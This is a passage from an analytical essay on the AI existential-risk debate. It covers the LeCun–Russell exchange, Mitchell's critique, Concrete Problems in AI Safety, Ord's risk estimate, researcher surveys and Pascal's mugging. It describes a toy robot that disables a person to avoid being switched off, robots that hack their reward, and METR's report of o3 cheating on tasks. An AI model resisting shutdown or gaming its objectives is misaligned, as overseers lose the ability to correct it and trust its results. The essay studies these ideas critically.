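On 26 September 2019, shortly before *Human Compatible* came out, Scientific American published *Don't Fear the Terminator*, in which LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that machines would not seek power. They wrote that people associate intelligence with dominance because the two went together in primate evolution, but that intelligence no more produces a drive to dominate than horns do. Orangutans, for example, are intelligent but mostly solitary, and female Asian elephants cooperate without clear hierarchies. LeCun and Zador also argued that AI never needed a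 survival instinct because it did not evolve by natural selection.

Zador and LeCun also wrote that intelligence supplies the means to a goal, not the goal itself, which is very close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. They found this reassuring because it meant that people would choose the goals. But their essay did not address instrumental convergence, the idea that a machine can have reasons to survive without any instinct to do so.

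LeCun posted the essay on Facebook, and a commenter raised this point. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion that followed, which is probably the most direct public argument that leading AI researchers had about one of Bostrom's premises. Russell described a toy problem in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is 1 per cent, leaving the person alone is worth 0.99 and pressing the button is worth 1. The robot therefore presses the button, even though it has no hatred or instinct to survive.

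Zador objected that attacking people would be risky, because they might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. If pressing the button had a 2 per cent chance of ruining the errand, it would be worth only 0.98, and the robot would leave the person alone. Both men were right about the cases they had in mind. Russell had shown that a robot can resist being switched off without having a survival instinct, and Zador that its decision depends on how much resisting would endanger its task. But Zador's objection offers little reassurance about machines powerful enough to resist at low risk. He suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch, and Russell replied that he wanted to avoid that too.

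LeCun replied that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. He said designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and incompetent not to include a way to add new ones. He also argued that even a brilliant machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, and that people could build a second machine to defeat it. He compared Russell's worry to saying that cars without brakes would kill people.

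His point about adding safeguards later is the weakest, because it assumes that the machine will let people change its objective. Bostrom argued that a capable machine has a reason to prevent that. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, asked why anyone would build a machine that was not aligned with human values. Russell answered that people did so all the time, for example by building social media systems to maximise clicks. LeCun, who worked for Facebook, said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Both men thought this proved their point, Russell because Facebook had given a very powerful system the wrong objective, and LeCun because the company had noticed the problem and fixed it.

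The Facebook example supports Russell's claim that competent companies choose bad objectives. It cannot show whether people could correct a much more capable machine, because Facebook's software could not resist correction. LeCun eventually described the disagreement in similar terms. He accepted that nobody can foresee all the effects of an objective and that people must be able to update it, but he doubted that anyone would accidentally build a machine that was both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct. He also said that almost no AI system of the time was autonomous, and that they were "arguing about the sex of angels" until someone had a design for an autonomous one.

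Nobody in the exchange told Russell that he did not understand AI. Yoshua Bengio, who had prompted LeCun to answer Russell, tried to summarise the argument by suggesting that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the alignment problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk of catastrophe. If so, they disagreed partly about how much risk to tolerate, which nobody can settle with a toy problem.

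### Melanie Mitchell and the "superintelligentsia"

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University and the Santa Fe Institute, replied to Russell in The New York Times. In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), she treated his book as an extension of Bostrom's argument rather than a new one, and called the two men and their allies the "superintelligentsia".

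Mitchell's main objection was that general intelligence cannot be separated into parts. She argued that people's emotions, desires and social judgement are bound up with their ability to think, so a machine with general intelligence would probably need something like them too. In her view, nobody could insert an objective into such a machine. Its goals would develop as it took part in human society, and its common sense would restrain it. She quoted Douglas Hofstadter, who had asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered, "perhaps not". She admitted that she could not prove her view, and thought such machines were many decades, if not centuries, away.

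Language models partly support Mitchell's view. Their developers do not insert a goal in the way Russell's standard model suggests, and the models learn much of their behaviour from human writing. But understanding what people want has not reliably stopped them from acting against it. METR found that OpenAI's o3 cheated on tasks while recognising that users would not want it to. Mitchell could answer that her claim does not cover o3 because it was not generally intelligent, but a machine may be able to do serious harm before it meets her standard for general intelligence.

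Russell therefore faced several of the same objections as Bostrom had, even though he was an AI researcher. LeCun and Mitchell both thought the machines in question were too far off to reason about. Mitchell, like Neil Lawrence, doubted that a machine could be brilliant yet lack common sense. LeCun trusted safeguards much as Davis had trusted an off switch. Mitchell also criticised the idea of a sudden jump to superintelligence, although Russell's case hardly depends on one.

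Critics no longer complained that the author did not know the technology, and Lawrence's complaint that the author had not defined intelligence also disappeared. Russell's profession may explain the first change and his definition the second. But Russell's argument also differed from Bostrom's, so comparing their receptions is a poor test of whether the author's profession mattered. Still, if being a philosopher had been Bostrom's main handicap, LeCun and Mitchell should have agreed with Russell more than they did.

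### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

A group of younger ML researchers had already tried a more drastic rewriting in June 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described research on accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that designers did not intend. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Sam Altman had thanked the first author, Dario Amodei, for comments on Altman's essay about superintelligence.

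"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cited Bostrom's book as the source of "extreme scenarios" about superintelligent agents. It argued that people could discuss accidents productively without such scenarios, and that invoking them could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", a problem it credited Davis and Lawrence with noticing. The paper did not call the scenarios impossible. It said that the risk of larger accidents was harder to judge, and that it was prudent to develop an approach that would still work as systems became more powerful.

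Their main example was an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean |
| Reward hacking | Turn off its cameras, because its reward depends on seeing no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a stray phone, because it cannot ask about every object it finds |
| Safe exploration | Experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
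| Distributional shift | Clean a factory in ways that were safe only in an office |

The first two problems arise because the designer chose the wrong objective. In the third, the designer knows the right objective but lacks the resources to check it often enough. In the last two, the objective is right but the robot learns badly or from unsuitable data.

The vase is an everyday version of Russell's omitted variables. Amodei and colleagues showed why it is difficult to solve this by penalising the robot for changing its surroundings. If the penalty measures any change from the starting state, the robot will also try to stop other people from changing things. It is better to compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is not always safe, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box. Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising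 a robot for having too much influence, using a standard measure from information theory. By that measure, a button that cuts off power to a million homes counts as only one bit of influence, because it is either pressed or not.

Ng's objection that there was nothing to work on would be hard to apply to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which suggested experiments for each problem, such as building a speech recogniser that knows when it is likely to be wrong. The paper also predicted that the problems would grow as more systems learned by trial and error, worked in complicated surroundings and acted without human approval. Researchers now routinely measure at least one of them, reward hacking.

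"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" left out much of Bostrom's argument. Its cleaning robot does not plot to gain power, or behave well only until it is strong enough to misbehave, and a researcher could work on all five problems without expecting superintelligence. The paper still showed the philosophers' influence. Amodei and colleagues cited work from FHI, though they described it as part of a "futurist community" that had not focused much on modern machine learning, and they thanked Toby Ord for helpful discussions.

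### Which author persuaded whom

Few AI researchers have said which author changed their minds. The clearest statement comes from Judea Pearl, who made probability central to AI in the 1980s. In an endorsement printed in *Human Compatible*, he wrote that the book "made me a convert to Russell's concerns" and that "unlike outside alarmists and futurists, Russell is a leading authority on AI". Pearl comes close to saying that Russell's standing in the field helped persuade him. But publishers choose endorsements to sell books, and Pearl did not say whether Bostrom's version of the argument had failed to persuade him.

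People outside the field gave Russell's credentials similar weight. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) described his book as proof that top scientists now thought AI safety worth writing about. A reviewer in Prospect saw no particular reason to give much credence to Hawking or Musk, since neither was an AI expert, but praised Russell's careful approach.

Bengio also endorsed the book as essential reading for anyone who cares about the future. In the Facebook exchange, he had said he liked the idea of a machine that is uncertain about the consequences of its actions and avoids those that might hurt people, a reason that didn't depend on Russell's standing. He still thought dangerous machines were "not for tomorrow", and he did not change his mind until 2023.

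## Toby Ord's one-in-ten estimate

In their 2019 argument, neither Russell nor LeCun said how likely a catastrophe was. Toby Ord gave an estimate in *The Precipice*, published in March 2020. He estimated that unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with humanity's, had a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He gave 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. His estimate for all existential risks together was 1 in 6, so AI accounted for more than half of the total.

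Ord's one-in-ten figure covers both extinction and a future in which people survive but have permanently lost control over what happens to them. People often quote it as the chance of extinction alone.

### How Ord reached the figure

Ord multiplied two judgements. He started from what he took to be the overall view of experts, that there was about a one-in-two chance of someone building AI agents that outperform people at almost every task in the coming century. He then judged that, if this happened, there was about a one-in-five chance that humanity would lose control of its future:

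1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10

Ord's one-in-two figure is a fair summary of confusing survey results. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, ML researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2136. Ord's century ended in about 2120, between the two dates. The one-in-five figure was Ord's own judgement, based on arguments about how hard alignment would be.

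Ord asked readers to treat all his figures as rough. He wrote that each could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means a range of about 3 to 30 per cent. The figures also assume that people will respond to the dangers, so they are lower than they would be if he had assumed no response.

Spread evenly over the century, the estimate looks small. If the risk *r* is the same every year, then

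(1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.9

and *r* is about 0.00105, or roughly 0.1 per cent a year. Over ten years that adds up to about 1 per cent. Someone who agreed with Ord could therefore expect an uneventful decade, and an uneventful decade would be almost no evidence against him.

But Ord did not claim that the risk was constant, and his reasoning implies that it is not. Machines that don't exist yet can't take control, so most of the danger comes after they arrive. The estimate should also rise as their arrival becomes more certain. Someone who was sure they would arrive this century, and still accepted Ord's one in five, would have to double his estimate to 20 per cent.

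In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord called the changes in AI mixed. He gave no new number, because he had rounded the old ones so coarsely that none had moved far. He was encouraged that language models are not inherently agents, so Bostrom's scenario did not directly apply to them. They had also been trained on so much human writing that he thought the challenge was now to make them care about ethics rather than to teach them about it. But the largest companies in the world were now racing each other. His point about agents has held up worst, since developers now sell powerful agents built from language models, which he had expected to be possible.

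### What ML authors answered

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers repeatedly since 2016. Her team wrote to everyone it could reach who had recently published at leading venues, which avoided the lopsided sample that weakened Müller and Bostrom's survey. In 2016, 352 people took part, about 21 per cent of those contacted. The 2022 survey had 738 participants (17 per cent), and the 2023 survey, which expanded from two venues to six, had 2,778 (15 per cent).

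All three surveys asked people to assume that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5 per cent in each survey. In 2022 the team added questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" and gave each participant one version at random. Grace and colleagues report the results.

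| What the question asked about | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Answers, 2023 | Gave at least 10%, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, assuming the machines exist | 5% | 5% | 2,704 | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | 5% | 5% | 1,321 | 47% |
| The same, because people could not control AI | 10% | 10% | 661 | 51% |
| The same as the second row, within 100 years | Not asked | 5% | 655 | 41% |

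The question with the hundred-year limit is the closest to Ord's. The median answer was 5%, half of Ord's estimate and well within the margin of error he gave for it. Two in five respondents answered 10% or higher.

The comparison is less favorable to Ord in the top row, which assumes that the machines exist. His matching figure there is one in five, four times the median. So he was more worried than the typical ML author about what would happen once the machines arrived.

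Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any cause, yet its median estimate was twice as high. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* suggested that this might have happened because different people answered the two questions, with the true median near the divide between 5 and 10 per cent. The 2023 figures support that explanation. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 as soon as half of them say 10 or more. In 2023, 51 per cent of respondents did so for loss of control and 47 per cent for AI in general, a difference that could easily be chance.

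Other effects of wording were too large to be due to chance. In 2023, respondents put even odds on machines that could do every task by 2047, but on machines that could do every occupation only by 2116. For the first kind of machine, people asked to name a year for a given probability put even odds at 17 years away, while those asked to give a probability for a given year put them at 34. Ord's one in two depends on opinions like these, so it can't be much more reliable than they are.

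Critics also suspected that worried people were more likely to reply. Grace answered in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that participants were paid, and that 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5 per cent among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This makes it very unlikely that committed campaigners produced the result, though it can't show what the 85 per cent who did not reply would have said.

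### How people quoted the surveys

In 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, two campaigners against harmful technology, told audiences that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of humans going extinct because they could not control AI. On her blog, Melanie Mitchell, who had argued against Russell in 2019, traced the claim to the 2022 survey's question about control, which 162 people had answered. The claim therefore rested on about 81 people, and most of those invited to take the survey had not responded. Mitchell was not convinced that the survey supported such a sweeping statement.

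She was right about the quotation, which also left out the words about disempowerment. Grace concedes that calling the results a "risk of extinction" can mislead, because some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind. But the small number of answers turned out not to matter much, because the team had chosen at random who saw the question. A year later 661 people answered it, and the result was similar, with 51 per cent giving a probability of at least 10 per cent.

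Tim van Erven, an ML researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the questions included no mechanism for human extinction and did not specify what the imagined AI could do or when. He thought such vague notions distracted from "mundane but much more urgent issues". Grace replied that it was worth running at least one survey to find out whether most AI researchers were concerned.

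His complaint about mechanisms is a good one, because a respondent who answers 5 per cent might be thinking of Bostrom's power-seeking machine or of a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus. Grace and colleagues also asked how likely each of eleven traits was to be present in some leading AI systems in 2043. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait that the median respondent thought less likely than not. Many ML authors may therefore have given estimates close to Ord's without sharing his reasons.

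### Surveys since 2023

Grace ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. The 2023 survey is still the standard comparison. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) put the 2023 survey's question about extinction to 241 language models and compared their answers with those of the 1,321 researchers. The models' median was 10 per cent, the same as Ord's figure. This is hardly independent support, since language models learn from text that includes the debate about Ord's book and these surveys.

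The newest survey of researchers dates from the same month. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of those questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked respondents what pace of progress would make them most optimistic, 35 per cent chose a slower one and 39 per cent a faster one. The questions differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but opinion has probably moved towards caution.

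Most other recent surveys questioned different kinds of people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recruited 272 specialists in AI risk, including policy advisers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard gave a median answer between 40 and 60 per cent before the speakers began. They had chosen to attend an event about existential risk, which probably explains much of the difference. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that three-quarters of participants in a forecasting survey put the chance of extremely bad outcomes above 10 per cent, and compared them to members of the AI safety community.

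### The case against any number

The most thorough objection came from the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argued that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for existential risk from AI.

One way to estimate a risk is to count past cases, as insurers do when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. But no machine has ever wiped out a species like ours. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

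Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts, from which they can work out how rare large ones are. They can also use physics to calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond. Some forecasters assume that a human-level machine needs about as much computation as a brain, but this is much shakier than the astronomers' assumptions and does not cover loss of control.

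That leaves personal judgement, or "feelings dressed up as numbers". Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among the AI experts and 0.38 per cent among the superforecasters. Another reason to distrust such estimates is that, in a related study, members of the public lowered theirs by a factor of nearly a million after seeing examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace doubts that this explains her results, since someone who means one in a million would enter 0 or 1 per cent in a survey, not 5.

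A good track record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never gives a probability below 1 per cent. If the two forecast different events, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show which was better under a commonly used scoring rule. If they forecast the same events, luck would affect both scores alike, and about 100,000 would be enough. That is still far more than anyone makes, so a forecaster could exaggerate the probability of rare disasters for a whole career without anyone noticing.

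They also suspect that most of the errors are overestimates. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and forecasting attracts people who already worry about existential risk. They conclude that policymakers should ignore surveys that only collect researchers' guesses.

Nearly all of these criticisms apply to Ord's figure. He had no past cases or theory to base it on, and the expert view behind his one-in-two estimate was a collection of guesses. But Narayanan and Kapoor showed only that the number has little support, not that it is too high. They accept forecasts as an academic exercise, but object to governments limiting people's freedom based on numbers that nobody can explain to the public.

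Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* to keep numbers but use more of them. Lohn compares the problem to a die with three hidden faces. One of the visible faces has a star and the other two are blank, which suggests a one-in-three chance of rolling a star. But the evidence guarantees only one star among the six faces and allows as many as four. Someone who says "25 per cent" about AI could similarly mean that there is solid evidence against catastrophe, or hardly any evidence at all. Lohn wants policymakers to ask separately how strong the evidence is on each side. Ord's factor of three indicates how far off he might be, but not how much of his estimate comes from evidence.

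### Deciding without a number

Grace replies to such objections that guessing is unavoidable. A government that rushes or regulates a technology relies on a guess about how large its benefits and harms will be, even if it never writes down a figure. She thinks the stated guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

A simple calculation shows what she means. Suppose a safety measure would halve the risk of a catastrophe and would cost 1 per cent of what the catastrophe would destroy. The measure is worth its price if the probability *p* satisfies

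*p* × 1/2 > 1%

that is, if *p* is above 2 per cent. A government that rejects the measure on grounds of cost is acting as if the probability were lower than that, even if it refuses to name one. Ord would accept the measure at 10 per cent, and so would the median ML author at 5 and the tournament's median AI expert at 3. The median superforecaster, at 0.38, would refuse. If the measure cost a tenth as much, the threshold would fall to 0.2 per cent and all four would accept it.

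For a measure like this, Ord's estimate and the typical ML author's lead to the same decision, while the superforecasters' leads to a different one. The example also counts against Ord's remark that a sceptic who put the risk at one in 100 might not be far from him in practice, since either figure would make it a global priority. The remark holds for measures that require little sacrifice. When a measure requires a large sacrifice, as halting AI development would, a factor of ten can determine whether it is justified, unless one values the loss so highly that almost any probability would justify it.

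Narayanan and Kapoor accept that governments must act, and recommend policies that would help whether the risk is large or negligible. They argue much more confidently against restrictions on AI development, which they call unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader reasonably objected in a comment under the essay that uncertainty "cuts both ways", and that people who can't estimate the risk can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in a note that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit freedom, which is a respectable political principle but has no bearing on how large the risk is.

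### The number's size and its source

By 2026 several prominent AI researchers had given figures at least as high as Ord's. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Spread evenly, that is over 1 per cent a year, about ten times the yearly rate implied by Ord's estimate, and it covers only extinction, a narrower outcome than Ord's. Geoffrey Hinton has said 10 to 20 per cent. Dario Amodei gave a 25 per cent chance of things going very badly, which need not mean extinction. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, gave no figure but spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction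 warning* (2026).

A list like this does not represent the field, because reporters seek out people with striking opinions, and LeCun still puts the risk at practically zero. But it shows that an estimate as high as Ord's no longer marks someone as an outsider. It may never have done so among ML authors, since 48 per cent of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance in 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

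Some evidence suggests that researchers still discounted other people's fears. In 2023, 55 per cent of those asked said that concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. The question did not mention philosophers, and respondents may have been thinking of the general public. Grace also ran a rough trial in 2022, sending some invitations without logos and others with various combinations of logos, including those of Oxford and the Future of Humanity Institute. Each version drew replies from 8 or 9 per cent of recipients before reminders. The trial measured only whether people replied, but an association with Bostrom's institute did not noticeably put researchers off.

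Axios reports that many people treated Hubinger's statement as either a public-relations blunder or deliberate "fear marketing" weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Critics could hardly say that he did not understand the technology, but an insider's estimate can evidently still raise suspicions of self-interest.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies equally to Hubinger and Ord, because neither has past cases or a tested theory to calculate from. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if they had to rely on anyone's estimates, they would choose the forecasting experts' over the AI experts'.

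## Pascal's mugging and the objection to tiny probabilities

If enough people could live in the future, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction can look more valuable than saving many lives today. Bostrom, Greaves and MacAskill have all quantified this idea. Two computer scientists, Vaden Masrani and Boaz Barak, have replied that these numbers are meaningless.

Bostrom's version is in a 2013 paper, "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority". He first assumed that a billion people would live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, each for a century. That makes 10¹⁶ lives, so lowering the chance of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. He then allowed for space settlement and digital minds, which gave 10⁵² lives, and assumed only a 1 per cent chance that this figure was right. Even so, he wrote, reducing the risk by "one billionth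 of one billionth of one percentage point" would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives.

The first calculation is correct, but the second does not give the result he stated. A billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is 10⁻²⁰, so the expected gain is

10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

Bostrom's published figure, a hundred billion times a billion, is 10²⁰. His inputs give a result ten billion times larger. The discrepancy doesn't weaken his argument, because he understated his case. But hardly any practical calculation could be wrong by a factor of ten billion and still support the same decision, so people who normally check their numbers against measurements have some reason to distrust a calculation that can.

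Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, argued that the effect on the far future is the most important feature of what people do today. They mostly judged options by expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. As a benchmark, they used a mosquito-net charity that saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For AI, they assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe over the coming century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1 per cent of such catastrophes. On these figures, $1 billion lowers the risk by one in 100,000, and $100 lowers it by one in a trillion.

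| Estimate of the future | Expected future lives | Equivalent lives saved per $100 spent on AI safety | Compared with $100 spent on nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 10²⁴ | 1 trillion | 40 trillion times as many |
| Low | 10¹⁸ | 1 million | 40 million times as many |
| Restricted | 10¹⁴ | 100 | 4,000 times as many |

The restricted estimate assumes that people never leave Earth, so the argument doesn't require space travel. But it still relies on guesses about AI, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence supports them. They answer that only unreasonable guesses would reverse the result. On the restricted estimate, for example, nets would be the better use of money if the chance of catastrophe were 0.001 per cent and $1 billion reduced that chance by only 0.001 per cent in relative terms.

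That reply is more convincing about the risk itself than about spending to reduce it. Surveys at least record what researchers think about the risk, but nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research reduces it. The spending could even do harm, for instance by helping companies build dangerous systems sooner. If the harm cancelled out the benefit, the expected gain would be zero, no matter how many people might live in the future.

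### The mugger's offer

Bostrom had already written about the best-known problem for this style of reasoning, Pascal's mugging. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the MIRI founder, invented the thought experiment in a blog post, according to EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, and Bostrom (2009) turned it into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a larger sum tomorrow. Pascal refuses, and the more money the mugger promises, the less Pascal believes him.

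The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep any promise he makes, however generous, at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet contains ten livres, which are worth one happy day to Pascal. In the passage reproduced in *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The expected gain is

10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 happy days

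for the price of one. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

Pascal may be wrong to assign the same probability to every promise. If he halved the probability each time the mugger doubled the offer, as he roughly did with the money, the mugger would gain nothing by promising more. This defence works well against a stranger who can invent any number, but less well against a number that comes from astronomy. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger relies on research papers instead of magic. Pascal checks online that Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years and accepts that ten quadrillion people could live on it in that time, the same figure Bostrom used. Pascal can still doubt that his wallet would help those people, but he can't accuse the mugger of making up the number.

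Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it always prefers a tiny chance of a large enough gain to a guaranteed moderate one. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of choosing between saving a thousand lives for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a million lives on average, a thousand times as many as the safe option, but it will almost certainly save nobody. They call this one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

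The forum essay *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* calculates that if the future holds 10²⁴ expected lives, spending the whole annual output of the United States to reduce existential risk by about one in 200 trillion would be as cost-effective as buying mosquito nets. Few people would support a government spending that much for so small a reduction in risk.

### The price of refusing

Fanaticism is difficult to avoid. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, whose argument Greaves and MacAskill summarise, connect the safe option to the gamble through a long series of small trades. Suppose each trade multiplies the number of lives saved by ten and the chance of success by 0.99. Each trade looks well worth accepting on its own. But after about 2,750 of them the chance of success is one in a trillion, and anyone who accepted them all has become a fanatic. To avoid this, a person must refuse one of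 the trades, even if it multiplied the lives by a million instead of ten. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. The only other option is to deny that someone who prefers B to A and C to B must prefer C to A, which most philosophers are reluctant to do.

Hayden Wilkinson accepted the fanatical conclusion in a 2022 paper, "In Defense of Fanaticism". He argued that people who reject it must let their choices depend on facts that should be irrelevant, such as what happened long ago in places they cannot affect.

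Others put an upper limit on value, an approach known as bounded utility. For example, let saving *N* lives be worth

*N* / (*N* + 1 billion)

which approaches 1 as *N* grows but never reaches it. Saving a thousand lives for certain is then worth about a millionth. The one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion is worth about a trillionth, so the safe option wins easily. The price is the kind of dependence that Wilkinson objected to. If the formula counts everyone who ever lives, and a trillion people already live in some distant galaxy, saving a thousand people here is worth about a million times less than it would be otherwise. It is hard to see why strangers in another galaxy should matter to that decision.

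In 2019 the philosopher Bradley Monton defended a simpler proposal, which is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. But the size of a probability depends on how finely one divides up the possibilities. For example, each ticket in a trillion-ticket lottery has a negligible chance of winning, even though one of them will win.

Greaves and MacAskill tentatively conclude that fanaticism does not defeat their case, partly because the chances involved may not be small enough to count as fanatical. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet. They estimate that $1 billion of AI safety spending has ten times that chance of preventing a catastrophe. For an individual who gives $10,000, however, the same estimate implies a chance of one in ten billion, and they concede that their case is less clear there. One argument on the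 EA Forum is that such contributions are like votes, because each voter has a tiny chance of deciding the result but the voters together certainly decide it. The comparison is fair if donors together have a reasonable chance of preventing a catastrophe, but it doesn't help with a project that would probably fail even if everyone paid for it.

### Masrani's undefined futures

Masrani (2020) published *against longtermism* while he was a graduate student in machine learning at the University of British Columbia. He was responding to an earlier draft by Greaves and MacAskill, in which a philanthropist called Shivani has $10,000 to give away. Assuming a quadrillion future lives were at stake, they calculated that giving the money to AI safety would do as much good as saving 100,000 lives, while spending it on malaria would save about three.

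He objected that the expected number of future people is undefined, so it cannot be compared with the three. He started from the claim that infinitely many futures are possible, since somebody might shout "1", "2", or any other whole number. Counting cannot give the share of these futures that end in extinction, because that would mean dividing infinity by infinity. To illustrate this, he pictured an endless row of alternating black and white balls, half of which appear to be black. If the same balls are rearranged so that two black ones come before each white one, two-thirds appear to be black.

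Masrani is right that counting fails here, but probabilities need not come from counting. Suppose that someone will shout a positive whole number tomorrow, and that the chance of its being *n* is 1/2ⁿ. The chances are a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, which add up to 1. The expected number is 2, whatever order the possibilities are listed in. No distribution can give every whole number the same chance, because the chances would add up to zero if each were zero and to infinity if each were any larger.

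Masrani posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum as *A case against strong longtermism*, and the discussion was friendly and unusually technical. Max Daniel separated two claims that the essay had conflated. The first is that no probability measure (a consistent way of assigning probabilities) exists on the set of possible futures, and the second is that many measures exist but nothing determines which is right. The first claim is false. As another commenter noted, a measure exists on any non-empty set, because one can always assign all the probability to a single outcome. Masrani confirmed that he meant the second, and said that this was why the lack of data mattered so much to his case.

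Daniel replied that the second claim would also rule out ordinary predictions. He was expecting guests for Christmas, and his housemate might walk in and shout any number, so there were also infinitely many futures containing his party. He could still estimate how many guests would come by ignoring the shouting. Similarly, a radioactive atom could decay at any of infinitely many moments. Physicists use a particular distribution for the decay because they have evidence for it, not because they have counted the moments.

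Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, thought that Masrani's argument proved "both too little and too much". It proved too little because it would fail if the universe were finite, although Masrani would presumably still dislike Shivani's reasoning. It proved too much because people such as traders regularly succeed in using expected values with subjective probabilities. Masrani replied to the first point that physically impossible futures belong in the set but have a probability of zero. This reply weakens his own argument, because if only finitely many futures have a probability above zero, the sum has finitely many terms and the expected value is defined.

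His second attempt was better. Masrani, in *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)*, brought in the Pasadena game, a puzzle from decision theory. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this happens on toss *n*, the prize is 2ⁿ/*n* dollars when *n* is odd, and the player pays that amount when *n* is even. The chance of stopping at toss *n* is 1/2ⁿ, so the expected value is

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

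In this order the sum is about 0.69. If each positive term is followed by two negative ones, the same terms add up to about 0.35, and other orders can produce any total. The game therefore has no expected value, even though nobody disputes its probabilities, which are those of a fair coin.

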